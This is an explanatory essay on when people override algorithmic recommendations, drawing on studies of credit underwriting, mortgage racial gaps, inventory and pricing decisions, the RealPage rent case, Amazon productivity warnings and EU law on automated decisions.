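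The two kinds of override need different success rates to break even. At the bank above, each failed loan cancels the gain from four good ones, so 100 low-side overrides break even only if 80 of the borrowers repay. But 100 high-side overrides break even if only 20 of the refused applicants would have failed to repay. An officer who turned away 75 good borrowers and 25 bad ones would still save the bank money.

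The bank can check only its low-side overrides, where officers approved applicants who scored below the cutoff. If 30 of 100 such borrowers were expected to default based on their scores and only 15 do, the officers probably knew something useful. To check its high-side overrides the same way, the bank would have to lend to some of the people its officers wanted to refuse. It learns little about either kind from a single override rate that combines them.

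### Mortgage software that lenders often overrule

Most American mortgages go through programmes in which a government-related body buys, insures or guarantees the loan. The lender enters the applicant's details into an automated underwriting system. The most widely used, Desktop Underwriter, belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The system analyses the applicant's credit history, savings, debts relative to income, and the loan's size relative to the home's value. It reports whether the risk is low enough and whether the loan meets the programme's rules.

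An underwriter in a separate department makes the final decision and is not bound by the software's recommendation. Underwriters can approve an applicant who failed the software's check, for example by accepting an explanation for a blemish in the credit history. They can also refuse one who passed if the income can't be verified or the home is worth less than expected. Lenders also add stricter rules of their own, known as overlays. Even when the government nominally covers the loss, a lender may worry about having to take back a bad loan or defend itself in court.

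*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential records to compare the recommendations with the lenders' decisions. Its main data cover nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. The first three rows of the table come from the study, and the last two are calculated from those three. Among all applicants, the two kinds of disagreement must add up to 9% and differ by 4 points, which gives 6.5% and 2.5%. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated ones could be off by up to about 0.75 points.

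| Share of applications | All | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended refusal | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| Lender refused | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Lender and software disagreed | 9% | 8% | 15% |
| Software accepted, lender refused | 6.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Software advised refusal, lender accepted | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

Lenders' decisions matched the software's recommendations 91% of the time, but lenders did not treat the recommendations as final. They approved roughly 40% of the applicants the software advised against, and about two-thirds of the people they refused had a positive recommendation. About 97% of approved applicants had a positive recommendation, mostly because the software recommended accepting nearly everyone.

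Lenders refused about 58% of applicants with a negative recommendation and 7% of those with a positive one. These figures don't measure the software's influence, because the applicants with negative recommendations were also riskier. Some decisions that differed from the recommendation weren't overrides, because the facts had changed in between.

### Where the racial gap in refusals comes from

Lenders refused Black applicants about twice as often as white applicants. The cause could be the recommendations, differences in financial risk, or the way lenders used their discretion. Bhutta and colleagues tried to separate these by comparing increasingly similar applicants. The table shows how much higher each group's refusal rate was than that of white applicants, in percentage points.

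| | All applicants | Same recommendation | Same recommendation, similar recorded risk and same lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The last column also adjusts for income, loan size, location and month. Most of the gap between Black and white applicants disappears because their recorded finances differed. For example, Black applicants' credit scores averaged 685, compared with 726 for white applicants.

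Requiring lenders to follow every recommendation would have left the gap nearly as large, because the software recommended refusal 8.5 percentage points more often for Black applicants than for white applicants. The software can't use race or neighbourhood, but it uses credit scores and debts, which may reflect earlier discrimination in jobs or education.

The recommendations had a gap of 8.5 points but account for only about half of the lenders' 9.1-point gap, for two reasons. Lenders approved many of the applicants whom the software advised against, which weakened its effect. They also refused others under their own rules, and those refusals too fell more heavily on Black applicants.

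The remaining gap of 1 to 2 points could reflect discrimination or risks missing from the data. Bhutta and colleagues found some evidence of missing risks by applying the same comparison to the software's recommendations. Among applicants with similar recorded finances, the software recommended refusal 1.5 points more often for Black applicants. The software isn't given applicants' race, so it must have been responding to something else, such as lower savings.

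Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were strictest with white applicants tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. The gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the most lenient third. The strict lenders' applicants did not look riskier. In a smaller set of 48 lenders, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell behind on payments, even after allowing for recorded risk. This fits the idea that strict lenders apply tougher standards to everyone on matters such as savings, and that minority applicants meet those standards less often.

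This explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants. For them, the software's own unexplained gap was close to zero, so any missing risks would have to be missing from the software too. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Those reasons may be accurate, but some applicants may also have received less help with their paperwork. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo documents. Such unequal treatment would happen before the underwriter weighs the recommendation, and would then look like a weakness in the application.

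Less human contact didn't reduce the gap. At online lenders that automate more of the process, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger than elsewhere. But the overall gap is much smaller than in the early 1990s, when a study by Alicia Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues tested only whether lenders treated similar applicants differently because of race, so their study does not settle whether the overlays are justified. A rule that applies to everyone can still exclude Black applicants at a much higher rate, and such a rule is harder for a lender to justify when the government carries most of the risk.

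### Suppliers with a slider

Mortgage records show how often lenders depart from a recommendation, but not whether they would do better with more freedom to do so. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in an experiment on trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers used a platform called Credit2B, which estimated each customer's chance of paying on time and converted it to a score from 0 to 100. The platform then recommended a credit line, starting from the maximum for a customer with a perfect score and reducing it for lower scores.

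From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers also had a slider that started at the recommended amount. They could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The recommendation remained the default but became easier to override. Many suppliers needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved internally, and moving the slider changed the figure in the report.

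The other suppliers could also depart from the recommendation, though some needed a manager's approval. Before the experiment, the amount customers owed differed from the recommended line by 62% on average. After the change, this difference grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider moved credit between customers through many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more overall.

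The share of customers' bills that became overdue fell 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. The improvement came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better with publicly listed companies or with private ones that had social media accounts.

The most likely reason is that suppliers know things about obscure customers that the platform can't find out. One supplier had noted that a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. Suppliers also adjusted credit more for customers they had recorded comments about. For better-known companies, the model probably already had most of the useful information.

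Discretion made payments worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But suppliers with the slider also had a 68% larger rise in orders, so some of them may have accepted late payment to win sales. The order figures cover each supplier as a whole, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from those same customers. If they did, some overrides that look like mistakes in the payment records may have been good business, because the model predicted late payment and suppliers also wanted to sell more.

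The experiment followed payments for only two months after the month in which the slider appeared, and the platform did not record who moved it. Random assignment makes the overall improvement fairly convincing. The differences between groups of customers are less certain because the researchers did not preregister which groups they would compare, although they based the groups on earlier theory.

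### Showing officers the model's reasons

The suppliers had information that the model lacked. A reviewer can also improve on a model by noticing when it has made a mistake with the information it has. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied this in a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. Some people saw much more information about the applicant than others, and some in each group also saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

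Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that showing people the reasons made their overrides more selective and more accurate, but not much more frequent. The algorithm was already very good, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later failed to repay.

Overrides can become more useful without becoming more common. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 applications, and an officer overrides five of its recommendations. If four of those five recommendations were wrong, 93 of the final decisions are right. If the officer picks the five at random, an average of 0.5 will have been wrong, and an average of 86 final decisions are right. The agreement rate is 95% in both cases.

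Noticing when the algorithm contradicted itself helped people choose well. For instance, it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a long, clean repayment record among its main reasons. An officer who sees only the word "refuse" can't spot this. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that when people made decisions differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often but didn't get better results. An officer who weighs income more heavily than the model does will override it more often, but there is no particular reason to expect those overrides to be right.

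Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the calculation would predict for an accurate model. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a related field experiment at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators did best when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias. Explanations are probably most useful to someone who can check them against the applicant's file.

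### A Chinese lender that brought its officers back

At a lender in eastern China that serves small business owners, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought in experienced officers to decide with the AI's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of businesses. Part of the officers' job was therefore to find good borrowers the AI would turn down.

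The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusal. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who usually spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then decides and must write down the reasons.

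*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them, so a "refuse" recommendation was not final at this company.

That figure is the share of approved loans that the AI had refused, not the share of the AI's refusals that officers overrode. The override rate can't be calculated because the sample contains only approved loans, as privacy law prevents the company from keeping records of people it rejects. Suppose officers approved 512 loans, of which the AI had refused 312, or 61%. Those 312 would be 39% of the AI's refusals if it had refused 800 applicants in all, but only 10% if it had refused 3,120, and the published data fit either case. According to the company, officers rarely rejected applicants whom the AI had accepted, so nearly all of their reversals were low-side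 overrides.

Officers could also override the AI on the amount, interest rate and length of a loan, even when they agreed with it about whether to lend. On average, officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.5% for about 25 months, while the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months.

### Did the officers add value?

It is hard to tell whether these changes made money overall. Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. By this measure, the officers' changes raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent, or about 1,000 yuan per loan.

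The result depends partly on the interest rate assumed for loans the AI had refused. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent that money to other customers at the previous month's average rate. This lowers the average rate in the AI's hypothetical results to 16.4%, from the 18.2% it actually recommended. A lower rate makes the AI look less profitable relative to the officers. The average gain is small enough that a different assumption could plausibly erase it, so it is only weak evidence that the officers helped.

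The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to repay on the AI's terms. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, partly because the company collects debts aggressively, including by contacting borrowers' relatives. When nearly everyone repays, larger loans earn more, and differences in loan size explain most of the officers' effect on profit. The calculation leaves out the officers' pay.

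The differences between loans are more informative than the average. Officers reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of loans and increased it on most of the others. The table shows, in percentage points of the amount lent, how their contribution differed when a loan had a given feature. Some figures are calculated from the published effect sizes.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
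|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +0.2 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same town | −1.0 |
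| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | −0.6 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | −0.4 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.2 |

The gains all involve soft information. For example, one officer learned that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The AI had data on the debts, but probably none showing that the spending had ended.

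Personal ties had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Loans did worse compared with the AI's recommendations when the officer and borrower came from the same town, which suggests favouritism, even though the tie might have helped the officer judge the borrower's character. The company displayed each officer's progress towards targets on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind also added less value. They had a reason to approve doubtful applicants that was unrelated to what they knew about them.

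Chen and colleagues interpret the results for borrowers with other loans, and for officers who asked for documents again, as signs of algorithm aversion. This evidence is indirect, because an officer might ask for a document when something about the application already looks wrong, and several existing loans may make a case harder for anyone to judge. The effects of holidays and busy hours are consistent with tiredness but fairly small.

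In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on two equally weighted measures: how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans went bad. Notes about family support and business prospects were then linked to larger gains, and shared home towns and remote areas to smaller losses. But the losses linked to pressure from colleagues, tiredness and possible algorithm aversion grew. Rewarding good decisions seems to have helped officers use their own knowledge better, but also made them more confident in overruling the AI when they shouldn't have. The company separated the lending and sales departments around the same time, so the new pay rules may not have caused all these changes.

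### Human and machine underwriters for car loans

The Chinese officers always had the AI's advice, but human underwriters in an American experiment decided without it. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that one of the ten largest American car lenders randomly assigned applications to either a human underwriter or a fully automated system. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and 6.8% fewer ended in non-payment.

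According to the researchers' 2021 slides, the experiment covered about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships and led to about 140,000 loans. Profit was 26.4% on the human underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the machine's. The machine charged about 0.4 percentage points more interest, and its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to stop paying. The underwriters and the machine worked separately, so these results don't show how well the underwriters would have done with the machine's advice.

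Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complicated ones, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly steady. In the slider experiment, by contrast, human judgment helped most with obscure customers, perhaps because a supplier who has dealt with a customer for years knows things that no database contains. A car lender's underwriter, working on an application from a dealer, probably has less private knowledge and mainly needs to combine many recorded facts, which machines do well. The Chinese results follow the same pattern, with gains from conversations with borrowers and losses when borrowers had several other debts.

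The human underwriters also had a reason to work around the rules. Lenders compete to buy loans from dealers, and this company required special approval and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower's business could offer a cheaper loan just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues found that the human underwriters' loans just under 125% went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a non-payment rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the human underwriters' loans.

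### A score that committees had not yet seen

In the Colombian experiment, people worked differently when they knew they would receive a score, even before it could affect their judgment. At BancaMia, a committee of three or four people, including the loan officer and the branch manager, discussed each application. Loan officers had already screened out the weakest applicants, so the committee rarely rejected anyone and mostly decided how much to lend. It could also pass a difficult case to a regional manager. Members' bonuses counted the loan regardless of who made the decision, so they lost little by passing it on.

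Paravisini and Schoar randomly chose which applications a committee received a credit score for. When they had a score, committees spent more time on the difficult applications and sent half as many of them to the regional manager. The average loan size and the default rate stayed the same.

For some applications, the committee had to record a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards. About 75% of the increase in decisions came at this stage, before the members had learned anything new about the borrower. But everyone in the room would soon see from the score whether the case was easy, and passing an easy case to the boss would then have been embarrassing.

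Dell'Acqua's model predicts that people check less when they can see a good recommendation. These committees could not save effort by copying a score they hadn't seen yet. After the score appeared, they never reversed a provisional rejection, and they sent the manager only one case that they had already decided.

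## Operations: stock, staffing and prices

Managers decide on stock, staffing and prices daily or weekly, and soon see the results in unsold goods, queues or empty shelves. Researchers can therefore judge overrides sooner than in credit, where a loan may take years to fail. Companies have also let researchers run experiments in which only some products had human review.

### From a forecast to a proposal

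Planning software starts by forecasting demand. If the forecast is 120 customers an hour at a shop's tills and one cashier can serve 40, the software proposes a rota with three cashiers, chosen from staff who are available and have had enough rest. To recommend a price, it estimates how many units would sell at each possible price and usually picks the one that should bring in the most revenue or profit.

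For an order, it adds some spare stock to the forecast and subtracts what the shop already has. Suppose it expects the supermarket from the first section to sell 70 cases of yoghurt before the next delivery. It adds five cases in case sales are higher and subtracts the 15 on the shelf:

order = 70 + 5 − 15 = 60 cases

Because of the school closure, the manager expects to sell only 50 cases and orders 40. Suppose each unsold case expires and costs the shop £4, while each case it is short costs it £6 in lost profit. The table shows the cost of each order.

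| | Customers want 50 cases | Customers want 70 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order 60 (75 available) | 25 left over: £100 | 5 left over: £20 |
| Order 40 (55 available) | 5 left over: £20 | 15 short: £90 |

The override saves £80 if the manager is right about the school and costs £70 if the closure makes no difference. It is worth making if the manager thinks the lower demand is at least 47% likely.

### Too many proposals to consider

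Managers place too many orders to think this carefully about each one. *Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* describes a retailer where 60 managers made over 300,000 ordering decisions in several months, or about 5,000 each.

Hotel managers face even more proposals, because the software recommends a price for every type of room on every future date. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that used the same pricing service. Their data contain nearly six million daily prices over about 14 months, or roughly 1,500 per hotel per day. A manager who spent ten seconds on each would need more than four hours a day. These were mostly family-run hotels with about 50 rooms, where pricing was a small part of the manager's job.

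With this many proposals, the outcome often depends on what happens when nobody acts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers monitor the prices and can override them. At the hotels, the old price stayed in place until the manager logged in. Managers could then accept recommendations with one click, but had to open another screen to type in a different price.

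The hotel managers changed the price of a given room and date about once every 35 days, although the recommendation changed about once a week. When they changed a price, they used the exact recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommended price had moved by more than 10%. But most of the time the manager did nothing and the software's latest recommendation had no effect, so looking only at the price changes would exaggerate the software's control over prices.

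Garcia and colleagues estimate that the managers' decisions reduced the expected losses from wrong prices by 1–2%, compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set every price would have reduced these losses by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the benefit would have come from changing prices more often. These estimates come from a mathematical model of the managers' behaviour, and no hotel tested full automation.

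The model also implies that the software exaggerated its recommended price changes by about 20%, because a busy manager is more likely to act on a large change. When managers typed in their own prices, they changed them by only 0.72% on average for every 1% the software recommended, as if they were allowing for exaggeration. The researchers couldn't confirm this without access to the algorithm, and the managers may just have been cautious. If the model is right, a hurried manager who copies the recommendation sets a price that the software's designers would not have chosen for an automatic system.

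### Planners who adjust forecasts

Many companies ask planners to adjust the forecast before the software turns it into an order. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with what customers later bought. The data came from one retailer and three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and household goods. In three of the four companies, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often did harm. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

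An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail, although its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Staff from sales, marketing, production and forecasting met to discuss the software's forecasts alongside information such as promotion plans and weather reports. The manufacturers adjusted 61–92% of their monthly forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8–14% of its weekly ones. The table shows the median error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that planners changed.

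| | Software's forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The retailer's planners changed few forecasts, but they did not choose them well. About half the time they raised a forecast, sales came in below the software's original figure, so they should not have raised it at all. Among the smaller half of all their increases, the planners got the direction right only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The manufacturers' planners did better, but a minority of their increases were far too large, which raised the average error from 29% to 40% even though the median error fell.

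Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference between increases and cuts mainly to optimism. A sales team that has planned a promotion tends to expect it to succeed, while a planner probably needs a more definite reason to predict that sales will fall. The planners could also have raised forecasts deliberately to avoid running out of stock. All the forecasters interviewed said they aimed for accuracy, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

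When the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next month's forecast, the increase was wrong 43% of the time. Few of these increases should have been wrong if the planners had been right about a promotion and mistaken only about when its effect would arrive.

Planners may have made some adjustments to correct a poor forecast. For the retailer, assuming that sales would match the previous week's gave a smaller average error than either the software or the planners. Better software might have made many of these adjustments unnecessary.

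### What store managers knew about their shelves

Software can also forecast demand well and still propose orders at inconvenient times. Van Donselaar and colleagues studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets for *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010). Managers regularly ordered some products earlier than the software proposed, moving deliveries from busy days to quieter ones.

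The software did not account for the cost of unpacking and shelving goods, or for the extra sales a store might make by keeping its shelves better stocked. The managers improved on its proposals by considering both, and their changes depended on features such as a product's shelf space and the size of a case relative to the product's usual sales.

The researchers then used the managers' past changes to write a rule for adjusting the software's orders. The rule spread the work more evenly than the managers had and kept stock at similar levels. A chain that studies its overrides can build some of its managers' knowledge into the software, so that managers have fewer orders to correct.

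### Why staff order less after running out

Other overrides repeat a mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for packaged meat and ready-made meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. Staff accepted about 79% of the software's proposals unchanged. They cut 21% of the proposals for products that had recently run out, compared with 15% for products that had been in stock all week.

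The study's explanation for staff's unexpected response to running out is censorship bias, which means treating the number sold as the number customers wanted. Suppose a store stocks 30 lasagnes and sells out at three o'clock, but customers would have bought 45 by closing time. The software allows for the lost sales and proposes 45 for the next delivery. An employee who sees that the store sold 30 thinks the proposal is too high and orders 32. The store runs out again, and the sales figure of 32 seems to prove the employee right.

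Staff also cut proposals that were large compared with their recent orders, and this tendency explained more of the cuts than censorship bias did. But the cuts that followed a stockout were more likely to cause another one. Pay and budgets are unlikely explanations, because staff earned a fixed salary plus a bonus based on the store's annual profit, and had no limit on what they could spend on orders.

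Store managers may not see all their mistakes within days. They can count the yoghurts they throw away, but they can't tell from an empty shelf how many more they could have sold.

The researchers also used data from two other stores to simulate a rule that blocked cuts after a recent stockout. The rule reduced new stockouts and increased stock costs only slightly, but it would also stop employees from ordering less for a good reason, such as the school closure in the yoghurt example.

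### Two experiments with opposite results

The strongest evidence on the value of overrides comes from two field experiments in car parts retail. The first, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), found that profitability fell by 5.77% when merchants overrode a data-driven tool. Overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but reduced them for mature and declining ones. Software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, so a merchant who knows which cars are becoming popular may have useful information. An older part's sales record probably contains most of what the merchant knows.

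The second experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the software's forecasts than when the software worked alone.

The type of override may help explain the difference. In the second experiment, merchants changed the demand forecast, and an algorithm then worked out how much to stock. In the yoghurt example, a manager who enters a forecast of 50 cases gets an order of 40, which still includes the five spare cases. A manager who types in the order directly might subtract 15 from 50, order 35 and forget the spare stock. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override, and other differences between the experiments could also have mattered.

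The gain from human adjustments varied widely between products. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The researchers divided the products into ten equal groups by their profit in the previous year. The top two groups had earned about 83% of that profit and accounted for 97% of the net gain from the adjustments. In two of the lower groups, the adjustments clearly reduced profits.

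Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of the more profitable half and almost as many, 79%, of the less profitable half. They may have taken more care when more money was at stake. If so, a retailer could keep most of the benefit by having merchants review only the top fifth of products, which would also give them more time for each one.

More accurate forecasts do not always lead to higher profits, because some errors cost more than others. In the yoghurt example, ordering ten cases too many costs £40, while ordering ten too few costs £60. A planner judged only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the cheaper error.

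### Zara's managers and the end-of-season sales

Pricing managers at the fashion retailer Zara often overrode its software to clear stock. The software recommended weekly price cuts during end-of-season sales. In a 2008 trial in two countries, it raised sales revenue by 5.8%, and Zara then gradually introduced it elsewhere. Managers had the final say, but the company expected them to follow the recommendations because their bonuses depended on revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in winter 2010 managers accepted 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% where franchise companies ran them.

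When managers departed from the software's recommendations, they usually cut prices further. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Before Zara had the software, managers usually cut a price when they expected stock to be left at the end of the sales. But cutting prices to clear stock doesn't always maximise revenue. Suppose a store has 100 jumpers left. At €20 it would sell 60 and take €1,200, while at €10 it would sell all 100 but take only €1,000. The software would recommend €20 to maximise revenue, while a manager worried about the 40 unsold jumpers would choose €10.

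The overrides fit this explanation. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out. The software's screen may have encouraged the old habit, because it still prominently displayed stock and the speed of sales.

Managers had hundreds of prices to set each week, and a larger workload sometimes led them to override the software more often. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price to set within a product group raised the probability of an override by 2.6 percentage points. Managers had long reduced the work by giving several groups of products the same price, which often meant overriding the software. A busy reviewer may therefore fall back on an old rule of thumb instead of accepting the software's answer. In franchise countries, more prices led to slightly fewer overrides, though the evidence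 for this is weaker.

In 2011 Zara began to show on the screen how much revenue each manager was earning relative to the original value of the stock, but this had no clear effect on the acceptance rate. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year. The acceptance rate in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara owned the stores. Managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations changed the most.

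Revenue also improved over this period, but Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so the improvement may have had other causes. The study did not measure the cost of each override. The 2008 trial is still the main evidence that following the software benefited Zara.

### RealPage and the rental market

A recommendation can also affect people outside the company that accepts it. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents, leases and empty flats. The software used this information to recommend rents to each of them, usually daily.

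A property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous rent or propose another figure. The complaint described several features that made accepting easier than refusing. Landlords could have recommendations within set limits accepted automatically. A manager who rejected a recommendation had to give a reason, and a RealPage pricing adviser might then question it or take the disagreement to the manager's superior.

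Estimates of how often landlords accepted RealPage's recommended rents vary widely. In 2022 former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage has said that landlords accept less than half of them for new leases. It denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, and that these could be to lower rents as well as raise them. Even a low acceptance rate would not prove that the software had little influence, because a manager who rejects a recommended rent may still move most of the way towards it.

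The main concern in the case was that many landlords following advice based on each other's data could stop competing on rent, even if they never spoke to each other. Suppose two neighbouring buildings both have empty flats. Each manager, working alone, would cut the rent from $2,000 to $1,900 to attract tenants from the other building. Software with private data from both buildings can predict that the flats will fill at $2,000 if neither manager cuts the rent, so it recommends that both keep the rent at $2,000. Each manager may have a good business reason to accept, but if both do, tenants lose the $100 a month that competition would have saved them.

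Careful review by each manager might not prevent this. A manager checks whether the recommended rent suits one building, and $2,000 may suit it very well. The harm would show up only in a comparison of rents across the whole market.

In January 2025 the Justice Department added six large landlords to the case. That November it proposed a settlement with RealPage, subject to court approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents and would train its models only on data at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement deals mainly with the data behind the recommendations, where the alleged coordination began.

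### Amazon's productivity warnings

Software that plans work can also measure whether employees keep up with it. In 2019 the technology site The Verge published documents showing that an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in just over a year. Amazon's system recorded how fast each person worked. In a letter about a labour dispute, a lawyer for the company wrote that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors.

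Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process. It denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone, and said that workers who fell behind received support and coaching first.

The two accounts are compatible if the software issued a warning by default and a supervisor could cancel it, for example because they knew a broken conveyor belt had slowed the worker down. But supervisors who could cancel a warning did not necessarily look into the reasons for it. To judge whether they did, we would need to know how many warnings they examined, how many they cancelled and whether they had enough time to talk to the workers. The published documents gave the number of dismissals but not this information.

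## What the law counts as a human decision

If Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had been in the European Union, the company's legal position would have depended partly on what its supervisors did with the warnings. EU law restricts important decisions that software makes alone more tightly than those in which a person takes part, so companies have a reason to say that a person took part. Courts and regulators then have to decide whether that person did enough for the decision to count as a human one.

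### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The main rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

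A company may still automate the decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The limits are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

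Under regulators' reading of "solely", a company can't avoid the rule just by having someone press a button, although a literal reading would allow it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes guidelines from 2017 in which the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". They also said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. A hiring manager who glances at the red-rated candidates and rejects them all would probably fail this test, but might pass it for the green-rated candidates, whose answers they read.

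### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and explained its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

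In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on Article 22 for the first time. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help. On the third condition, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role and affected the applicant significantly.

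The court also pointed out that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. People who face an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to provide it but generally couldn't, because SCHUFA had kept the details to itself, so an applicant could never find out why the score was low.

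The judgment makes it harder for lenders and scoring companies to rely on a loan officer's signature as evidence of a human decision. If the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the law can treat the score, which no person helped produce, as the decision. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies. The court left German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

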